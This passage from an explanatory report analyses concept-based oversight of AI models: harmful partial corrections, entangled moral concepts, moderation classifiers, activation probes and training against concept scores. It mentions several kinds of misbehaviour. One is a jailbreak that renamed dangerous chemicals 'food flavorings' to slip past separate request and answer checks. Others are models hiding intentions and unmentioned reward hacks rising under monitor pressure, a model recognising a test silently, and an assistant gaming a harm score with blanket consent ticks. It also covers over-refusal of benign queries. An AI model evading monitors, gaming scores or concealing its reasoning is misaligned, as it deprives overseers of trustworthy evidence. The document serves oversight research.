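Updating the other concepts after a correction doesn't always improve them. On pictures of animals, the first few corrections slightly lowered the average quality of the concept values. The corrected values were right, so the model must have made some of the others worse. Average quality recovered as the researchers corrected more concepts.

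### Corrections that make decisions worse

A supervisor will rarely correct every concept, so how the model performs after two or three corrections matters more than how it performs after all of them. Four months after the defence of leakage, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) showed that true corrections can make the final answer worse even when leakage nearly meets the conditions for being benign. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote this paper, and the earlier one had already acknowledged that benign leakage alone doesn't guarantee useful corrections.

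Their proof constructs a model in which this happens. Suppose compensation for a lost shift is 1 unit if the employee refused the change, plus 10 units if she needed the money for rent. The model has a named concept for refusal but none for need. Its residual stores only whether the need differs from the model's own value for refusal, so the part of the model that computes the answer has to combine the residual with that value to recover the need.

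Suppose an employee refused and needed the money, so she is owed 11 units, but the model wrongly sets refusal to "no". The residual is "different", so the answer part infers that she needed the money, and the model awards 10 units, 1 too few. The supervisor then corrects refusal to "yes". The residual is still "different", so the answer part now infers that she did not need the money and awards 1 unit, which increases the error from 1 unit to 10.

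If refusal and need are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, a model that misreads refusal in 1% of cases has an average squared error of 0.01. Correcting refusal raises that error to 1, even though localisation holds exactly and the residual lacks only 0.08 bits of the information it should contain. Giving need a larger weight can make the damage arbitrarily large.

That last part is less alarming than it sounds, because a larger weight also makes the compensation itself vary more. In this construction, the increase in squared error, as a share of the variance in compensation, is always less than four times the misreading rate, or less than 4% here. The theorem proves that the two conditions can't guarantee an improvement, but it doesn't show that a nearly benign model can go badly wrong relative to the size of the decisions it makes.

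The learned covariance of Marcou and colleagues would not fix this example by itself. The residual and the model's value for refusal are uncorrelated, because neither helps predict the other unless you also know the need. Correcting refusal would therefore leave the residual unchanged.

#### The bird experiment

Verghese and colleagues then looked for harmful corrections in trained models. They chose 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes and trained three models with residuals on each list. They corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders, and counted an order as harmful if the average error at any point before the end was higher than with no corrections.

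Among models trained with the endpoint loss, correcting all 50 attributes reduced the error on average, but 91.2% of the orders passed through a harmful state on the way. The researchers' remedy is a further loss,

max(0, error after one more correction − error before it),

averaged over randomly chosen corrections. It penalizes any step that makes the answer worse. They prevent this loss from altering the concept predictions, since the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by predicting the concepts differently. With both losses, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%.

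These percentages are a poor measure of how much damage the corrections did, because the threshold for "harmful" was almost zero. With the endpoint loss alone, the worst state found before the end raised the error by 0.0054 on average, equivalent to lowering the probability assigned to the right species from 50% to about 49.7%. The new loss reduced the increase to 0.0004. These are averages over all the test pictures, so the error could have risen much more for some of them.

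Accuracy stayed at about 78% with the remedy. Harm was more common when the listed attributes left out more of the information needed to identify the species. The same was true in simulations with five named concepts, where 84% of the orders were harmful without either loss.

#### Unfamiliar combinations

Verghese and colleagues point out that partial corrections can cause problems even when the list of concepts is complete. Changing one concept without changing those that usually go with it can produce a combination that was rare or absent in the answer part's training data.

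The shift data contain a clear example. Suppose the model reads a case as agreed, harmless and fair, when the observer's verdicts are the opposite on all three. The supervisor corrects them one by one:

| State of the three concepts | Cases in 100 with this combination |
|---|---|
| Agreed, harmless, fair | 28 |
| Did not agree, harmless, fair | 3 |
| Did not agree, harmful, fair | 12 |
| Did not agree, harmful, unfair | 28 |

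The first correction moves the model from one of the two most common combinations to one of the two rarest. An answer part trained on 1,000 cases would have had only about 30 examples of that combination, and its decision would depend on those few examples if the supervisor stopped there. With "theft" and "the owner consented", a single correction could produce a combination that can't occur at all.

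A bottleneck that treats corrections as evidence would reduce this problem. If the input gave no other information, the first correction would raise the probabilities of harm and unfairness to 0.8 and 0.7, and most of the bottleneck's samples would then be familiar combinations. The loss that Verghese and colleagues propose instead trains the answer part on odd combinations. They suggest concentrating that training on plausible combinations, which for entangled concepts would require knowing how the concepts depend on each other.

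#### From birds to moral concepts

Verghese and colleagues tested only bird pictures and synthetic data. The other experiments described here used x-rays, photographs of animals and celebrities, and simulated networks. The hiring rule comes closest to a moral judgement, but the researchers invented it. Parisini and colleagues' sarcasm detector, described earlier, is a bottleneck for text, but its concepts are positive and negative sentiment.

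Bird attributes are easier to correct than moral concepts because they have true values. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because they assume that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes. Even careful people who have read the same story disagree about consent. If a surgeon lies to a patient about insurance, a supervisor who changes "agreed" to "did not agree" may be applying medical law, while the model learned how consent, harm and unfairness are linked from the public's labels. If the model treats that correction as evidence, it will raise its harm and unfairness estimates as much as it would for cases in which the public sees no consent, such as those involving threats. A test of corrections to moral concepts would therefore have to take the corrections and the labels from the same people, or measure how much the answers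 change when they come from different people.

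## Supervising a model through entangled concepts

AI companies already supervise models through named concepts, but most of these are kinds of dangerous content, such as violence or help with weapons, rather than concepts like consent or fairness. The companies usually score each concept separately, though some systems judge several together.

### How AI companies use named concepts

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that gives each text a score and a yes-or-no flag in 13 categories, plus one overall flag. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines some categories as subsets of others. For example, "harassment/threatening" is harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so every text in that category is also harassment. A developer can look for contradictions by counting how often the model flags a text as "harassment/threatening"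 but not as harassment.

In tests from September 2024, the model did worse on each of the seven narrower categories than on the broader category that contains it. For example, its average precision was 0.637 for threatening harassment and 0.832 for harassment. Average precision is 1 for perfect scores and roughly equals the share of texts in the category for random scores. Narrower categories are normally rarer, which by itself lowers average precision, so the gap doesn't prove that combinations of concepts are harder to detect.

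Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes content filters that let developers set a threshold for each common type of harm. For complex or nuanced cases, it suggests also asking the language model Gemini to judge the content.

Other systems use probes. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe reads Claude's activations during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The main aim is to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes for detecting misuse of Google's models. They found that existing designs worked poorly when inputs became much longer, so a probe that passes tests on short texts may still fail in use.

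OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are closer to joint scoring. These language models read one or more written policies and reason about a text before labelling it. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if every label is right. The larger model scored 46.3%, and a model OpenAI uses internally scored 52.2%.

These figures are a poor guide to accuracy on a single policy. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model would need to be right 92.6% of the time on each to get all ten right 46.3% of the time. If all the errors fell on the same texts, it would need to be right only 46.3% of the time on each.

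### What separate rates leave out

The same problem arises when someone combines the rates of two concepts. In the running example, half of all cases are harmful and half lack agreement. A supervisor who knew only these rates and assumed the concepts were independent would expect each of the four combinations in a quarter of cases.

| Combination | Expected per 1,000 if independent | True number per 1,000 |
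|---|---|---|
| Harmful, did not agree | 250 | 400 |
| Harmful, agreed | 250 | 100 |
| Harmless, did not agree | 250 | 100 |
| Harmless, agreed | 250 | 400 |

If a company sent every harmful, non-consensual case to a human reviewer and estimated the number by multiplying the rates, it would plan for 250 cases and receive 400. Accurate scores on clear texts would still give the right count, as with a bottleneck's separate outputs.

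Only the 200 cases in the two middle rows can show whether a model distinguishes harm from a lack of agreement. A harm score that is right 95% of the time in the two common combinations and 50% of the time in the two rare ones would still be 86% accurate overall.

The rare combinations can also become common when the model moves to a new setting. Suppose the company uses the same harm score at a second workplace, where employees ask for most changes themselves and 900 of 1,000 cases have agreement. If agreement affects harm as before, 180 of the 900 agreed cases and 80 of the other 100 are harmful. A "harm" score that actually detects a lack of agreement would catch only 80 of the 260 harmful cases, or 31%, down from 80% at the first workplace. Its overall accuracy would still be 80%, so a supervisor who watched only that figure would miss the drop.

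To test the rare combinations, a supervisor has to choose cases deliberately. Estimating the error rate for one combination to within about 5 percentage points takes up to 385 cases of it. Harmful cases with agreement make up a tenth of the shift data, so a random sample would need about 3,850 labelled cases to include 385 of them. Writing or searching for such cases takes much less work, but the supervisor should check that they resemble real ones.

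OpenAI used a similar idea in training. It filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a "black blanket", which made it harmless. The insult appears in both versions, so the model can't classify the sentence from the insult alone. Adding 69,000 such examples raised an earlier model's average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

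An average over ordinary traffic can hide errors on rare combinations of concepts. During a month of use, Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. If legitimate questions about chemistry and biology made up 1% of the harmless queries and received all the refusals, the system would have refused 5% of those questions. The refusals may have been spread much more evenly, but the average doesn't show how they were distributed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that the cybersecurity classifiers will keep blocking some benign or borderline uses. People who defend computer systems often need to discuss attacks, so queries that look dangerous but are legitimate are worth testing separately.

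### Error rates for single moral concepts

Before testing combinations, a supervisor needs to know how often each score is wrong. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, asked several language models which of five moral concerns appeared in about 18,000 Reddit comments and 35,000 tweets. The table gives their results for Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, with a simple prompt. "Missed" is the share of posts expressing a concern where the model failed to identify it, and "false alarms" is the share of posts without the concern that the model marked as having it.

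| Concern | Reddit: missed | Reddit: false alarms | Twitter: missed | Twitter: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.6% | 19.2% | 25.4% | 33.9% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 20.1% | 32.2% | 19.7% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 10.0% | 67.6% | 8.3% |
| Authority | 57.3% | 14.4% | 58.3% | 13.9% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 6.4% | 64.6% | 9.5% |
| Any of the five | 17.8% | 36.9% | 15.2% | 32.8% |

OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, missed more posts for every concern on both platforms, including 85.7% of the Reddit comments about sanctity. Both models are several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence of how the best current models perform.

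Skórski and Landowska also combined the labels in a way that makes the models look worse. They counted a post as involving a moral concern if any annotator marked that concern, so a model that agreed with most of the annotators could still be scored as wrong. They also found that models assigned fewer concerns per post than the combined human labels contained, and concluded that models fail to recognize overlapping moral concerns. But if one annotator marked care and another marked fairness, the combined label contains both, even if no annotator saw both. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from pooling the annotators' labels.

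A smaller model trained on part of the same data had higher precision and recall than Sonnet 4 for all five concerns on both platforms. Precision is the share of the posts a model marks that have the concern, and recall is the share of posts with the concern that the model marks. When Skórski and Landowska trained the smaller model on tweets and tested it on Reddit, it lost most of its advantage there. It had probably learned the habits of one group of annotators and the style of one platform, along with the concepts.

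These error rates don't show how well a model detects two concerns together. Suppose Sonnet 4's miss rates for care and fairness on Reddit also held for comments that involve both. Sonnet 4 would identify both concerns in 35% of those comments if its errors were independent, but the true figure could be from 19% to 51%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A supervisor often has to combine several scores into one estimate. Double counting occurs when two scores carry some of the same information but the supervisor treats each as independent evidence.

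Suppose the supervisor knows that a shift change was harmful and that the employee did not agree to it, and wants to estimate the probability that the observer called it unfair. The initial probability of unfairness is 0.5, so the odds start at 1 to 1. Employees did not agree in 70% of unfair cases and 30% of fair ones, which multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. Harm occurs in 62% of unfair cases and 38% of fair ones, which would multiply the odds by another 0.62 / 0.38, or 1.63. The resulting odds are 3.8 to 1, a probability of 79%.

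The true probability is 70%. Harm is evidence of unfairness only because harmful cases usually lack agreement, and the supervisor has already counted the lack of agreement.

The same multiplication can be correct for a different question. Suppose the supervisor knows that the case was harmful and unfair and wants to estimate whether the employee agreed. Harm multiplies the odds of no agreement by 4 and unfairness multiplies them by 2.33, which gives odds of 9.3 to 1, or 90%. This exactly matches the table of 100 cases, where the employee had not agreed in 28 of the 31 cases that were both harmful and unfair. Harm and unfairness are correlated only through agreement, so each provides new evidence about it. Double counting therefore requires the two scores to be related even among cases with the same answer to the supervisor's question, not just across all cases.

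Adding scores has a similar effect on thresholds. Suppose a company gives each case one point for harm, one for a lack of agreement and one for unfairness, and sends cases with three points to a senior manager. If the three were independent, 125 of every 1,000 cases would score three points, but 280 do. Much of that three-point total comes from one fact, the lack of agreement, rather than from three separate reasons for concern.

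Fitting the weights to labelled cases, rather than setting them by hand, avoids the problem. In this example, a logistic regression that predicted unfairness from agreement and harm would give harm a weight of zero.

Combining overlapping scores can still be useful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the probes and external classifiers in Anthropic's system capture complementary signals and can be more robust together than either is alone. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* says the final decision weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Unlike a sum, a weighted average doesn't grow just because both scores are high. Averaging helps more when the scores' errors overlap less. If the errors are the same size, an equal average halves the error variance when they are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 10% when their correlation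 is 0.8.

### Separate scores, joint models and verdicts

For detecting dangerous content, separate scores are often good enough. The supervisor only needs to know that at least one score is high, and a reviewer who sees a flag for "violence" knows what to look for. If one score goes wrong, an auditor can test it and change its threshold without touching the others. Linear probes also add almost no compute, and in 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that they could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. The company's current system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

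More mistakes are also acceptable in a first score that takes little compute if it only decides which cases get a closer look. But the number of false alarms still depends on how much the categories' errors overlap. If 13 categories each wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts, together they could flag anywhere from 1% to 13%, and would flag about 12% if their errors were independent.

A joint model is better when the input is unclear or somebody corrects a concept, because it can update its estimates of the other concepts. It can also prevent contradictions between categories linked by definition. But it has far more to learn, since thirteen yes-or-no categories have 8,192 combinations, and even a model limited to pairs would need 78 correlations. Some of these could be wrong in a new setting. Learning that a case was harmful raises the probability of no agreement to 80% at the first workplace,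 but only to 31% at the second. A joint model that stored the 80% figure would be wrong at the second workplace, while one that stored how agreement affects harm would need to update only the rate of agreement.

Judging two things together can catch what separate checks miss, as Anthropic found with texts rather than concepts. Its earlier system checked a user's request and the model's answer separately. Attackers got around this by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless by itself. A classifier that read the request and answer together cut successful attacks by more than half but used 50% more compute. Anthropic offset this increase by first running the probe, which needs little compute.

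Merging related concepts into a broader one can make detection easier. In the table above, Sonnet 4 missed 17.8% of the Reddit comments with any moral concern, but at least 31.6% of those with a particular concern. It also wrongly marked 36.9% of the comments that had none. A merged score for "possible mistreatment" could help a company choose which shift changes to review, especially if annotators can't reliably separate harm from unfairness. It would be a poor guide to what to do next, because the company may need to compensate an employee who lost money but apologize to one it never asked about the change.

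The supervisor could instead skip the concepts and ask a model for a verdict, such as whether to reverse the shift change. The model can then weigh the facts of each case, and people have to label only the final answer, but the supervisor has less to check. Although a model can write out its reasons, OpenAI warns that the written reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy it received. OpenAI has also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the gpt-oss-safeguard models.

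Another alternative to a fixed list of concepts is to describe activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn activations into text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand, so the method can find problems that aren't on a fixed list. But someone still has to interpret the descriptions, and setting a threshold is harder for a paragraph than for a number.

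For most purposes, it is probably best to score each concept separately, with methods that take little compute, and then judge the whole case more closely. This resembles what Anthropic already does. A joint model is worth its extra complexity when supervisors regularly correct concepts or ask "what if" questions.

### Training a model against a concept score

So far the supervisor has only used the scores to watch the model. The supervisor could also use them in training, for example by rewarding the model for doing its task and subtracting points for a high harm score. Training would then favor any way of lowering the score, and when harm is entangled with other concepts, some ways of lowering it work through those concepts.

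Suppose a company trains an assistant to arrange shifts and penalizes it with the mixed score from earlier, H + 0.5 × (1 − C). The average score starts at 0.75. If the assistant learns to ask employees first and make only changes they accept, the harm rate falls from 50% to 20% and the average score falls to 0.2. Training against a harm score has also increased agreement, which is a good side effect in this case.

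The assistant might instead learn to make employees tick a box saying they accept all future changes. If the score treats the tick as agreement but observers do not, the average score falls by a third, to 0.5, while observers still judge half of the changes harmful. If the "harm" score detected only a lack of agreement, the ticks would remove the entire penalty without preventing any harm.

Even a clean harm score can stop tracking harm during training. The probe's weights are fixed, but training changes the activations it reads, and the model may start processing harmful cases in ways the probe doesn't detect. Anthropic points out that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its outputs. This is a reason to trust probes against users who can change only the input, but a weaker reason to trust them during training, which changes the model itself.

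The best-known evidence comes from monitoring what models write. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that including a monitor of the model's written reasoning in the reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents under light optimization, but that models learned to hide their intentions when optimized enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, therefore argues that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which the share of unmentioned reward hacks (shortcuts that exploit the scoring) rose from 11.2% to 36.4% after direct pressure on the written reasoning. Because the signal in that run was text rather than a concept score, the result suggests a risk for probes but doesn't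 measure it.

In contrast, FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* suggests that detectors which withstand adversarial pressure could help developers produce aligned models in the first place, as well as find problems. This is reasonable in principle, and OpenAI's result with light optimization shows that such training can bring benefits. But a supervisor would need to show that the particular score withstands this pressure, and to check the concepts entangled with it.

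A mistake here would also be serious because the alternatives to monitoring activations may be getting weaker. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. If written reasoning becomes less informative, companies will depend more on monitoring activations, and training against those monitors could spoil the evidence they need most.

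A supervisor who trains against a score should keep some measures out of training. After training, people should judge a fresh set of cases for harm, agreement and unfairness, including cases that combine the three in rare ways. If the harm score has fallen much further than the harm people find, the score probably no longer measures the same thing. The supervisor should also use these measures sparingly to choose between training runs, because repeatedly picking the run that does best on them gradually makes them another training target.

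### A checklist for judging such a system

Someone who has to approve or audit concept-based oversight can ask the developers four things.

1. What does the system assume about how the concepts depend on each other? The developers should provide the correlations between people's labels and between the model's scores on the same texts, along with the rule that combines the scores. A system that sends any high score to a reviewer needs few assumptions. One that multiplies scores, adds them or carries a correction over to other concepts needs evidence for the dependence it uses.
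2. Which rare combinations did the developers test? They should report errors separately for cases such as "harmful but agreed" and "harmless but not agreed", with the number of cases in each. If the combinations will occur at different rates in use, they should recalculate the overall error for those rates.
3. What else changed when the developers steered, corrected or trained on one concept? The changes should match those in people's judgements, so the right amount is sometimes zero and sometimes not. For corrections, the developers should report results after the first few as well as after all of them, since partial corrections can make decisions worse.
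4. Whose judgements did the developers use? They should say who supplied the labels, how they combined disagreements and whether they kept each person's answers. The people who test the system should use the same meaning of each concept as the people who labelled its training data, or the developers should measure how much the difference matters.
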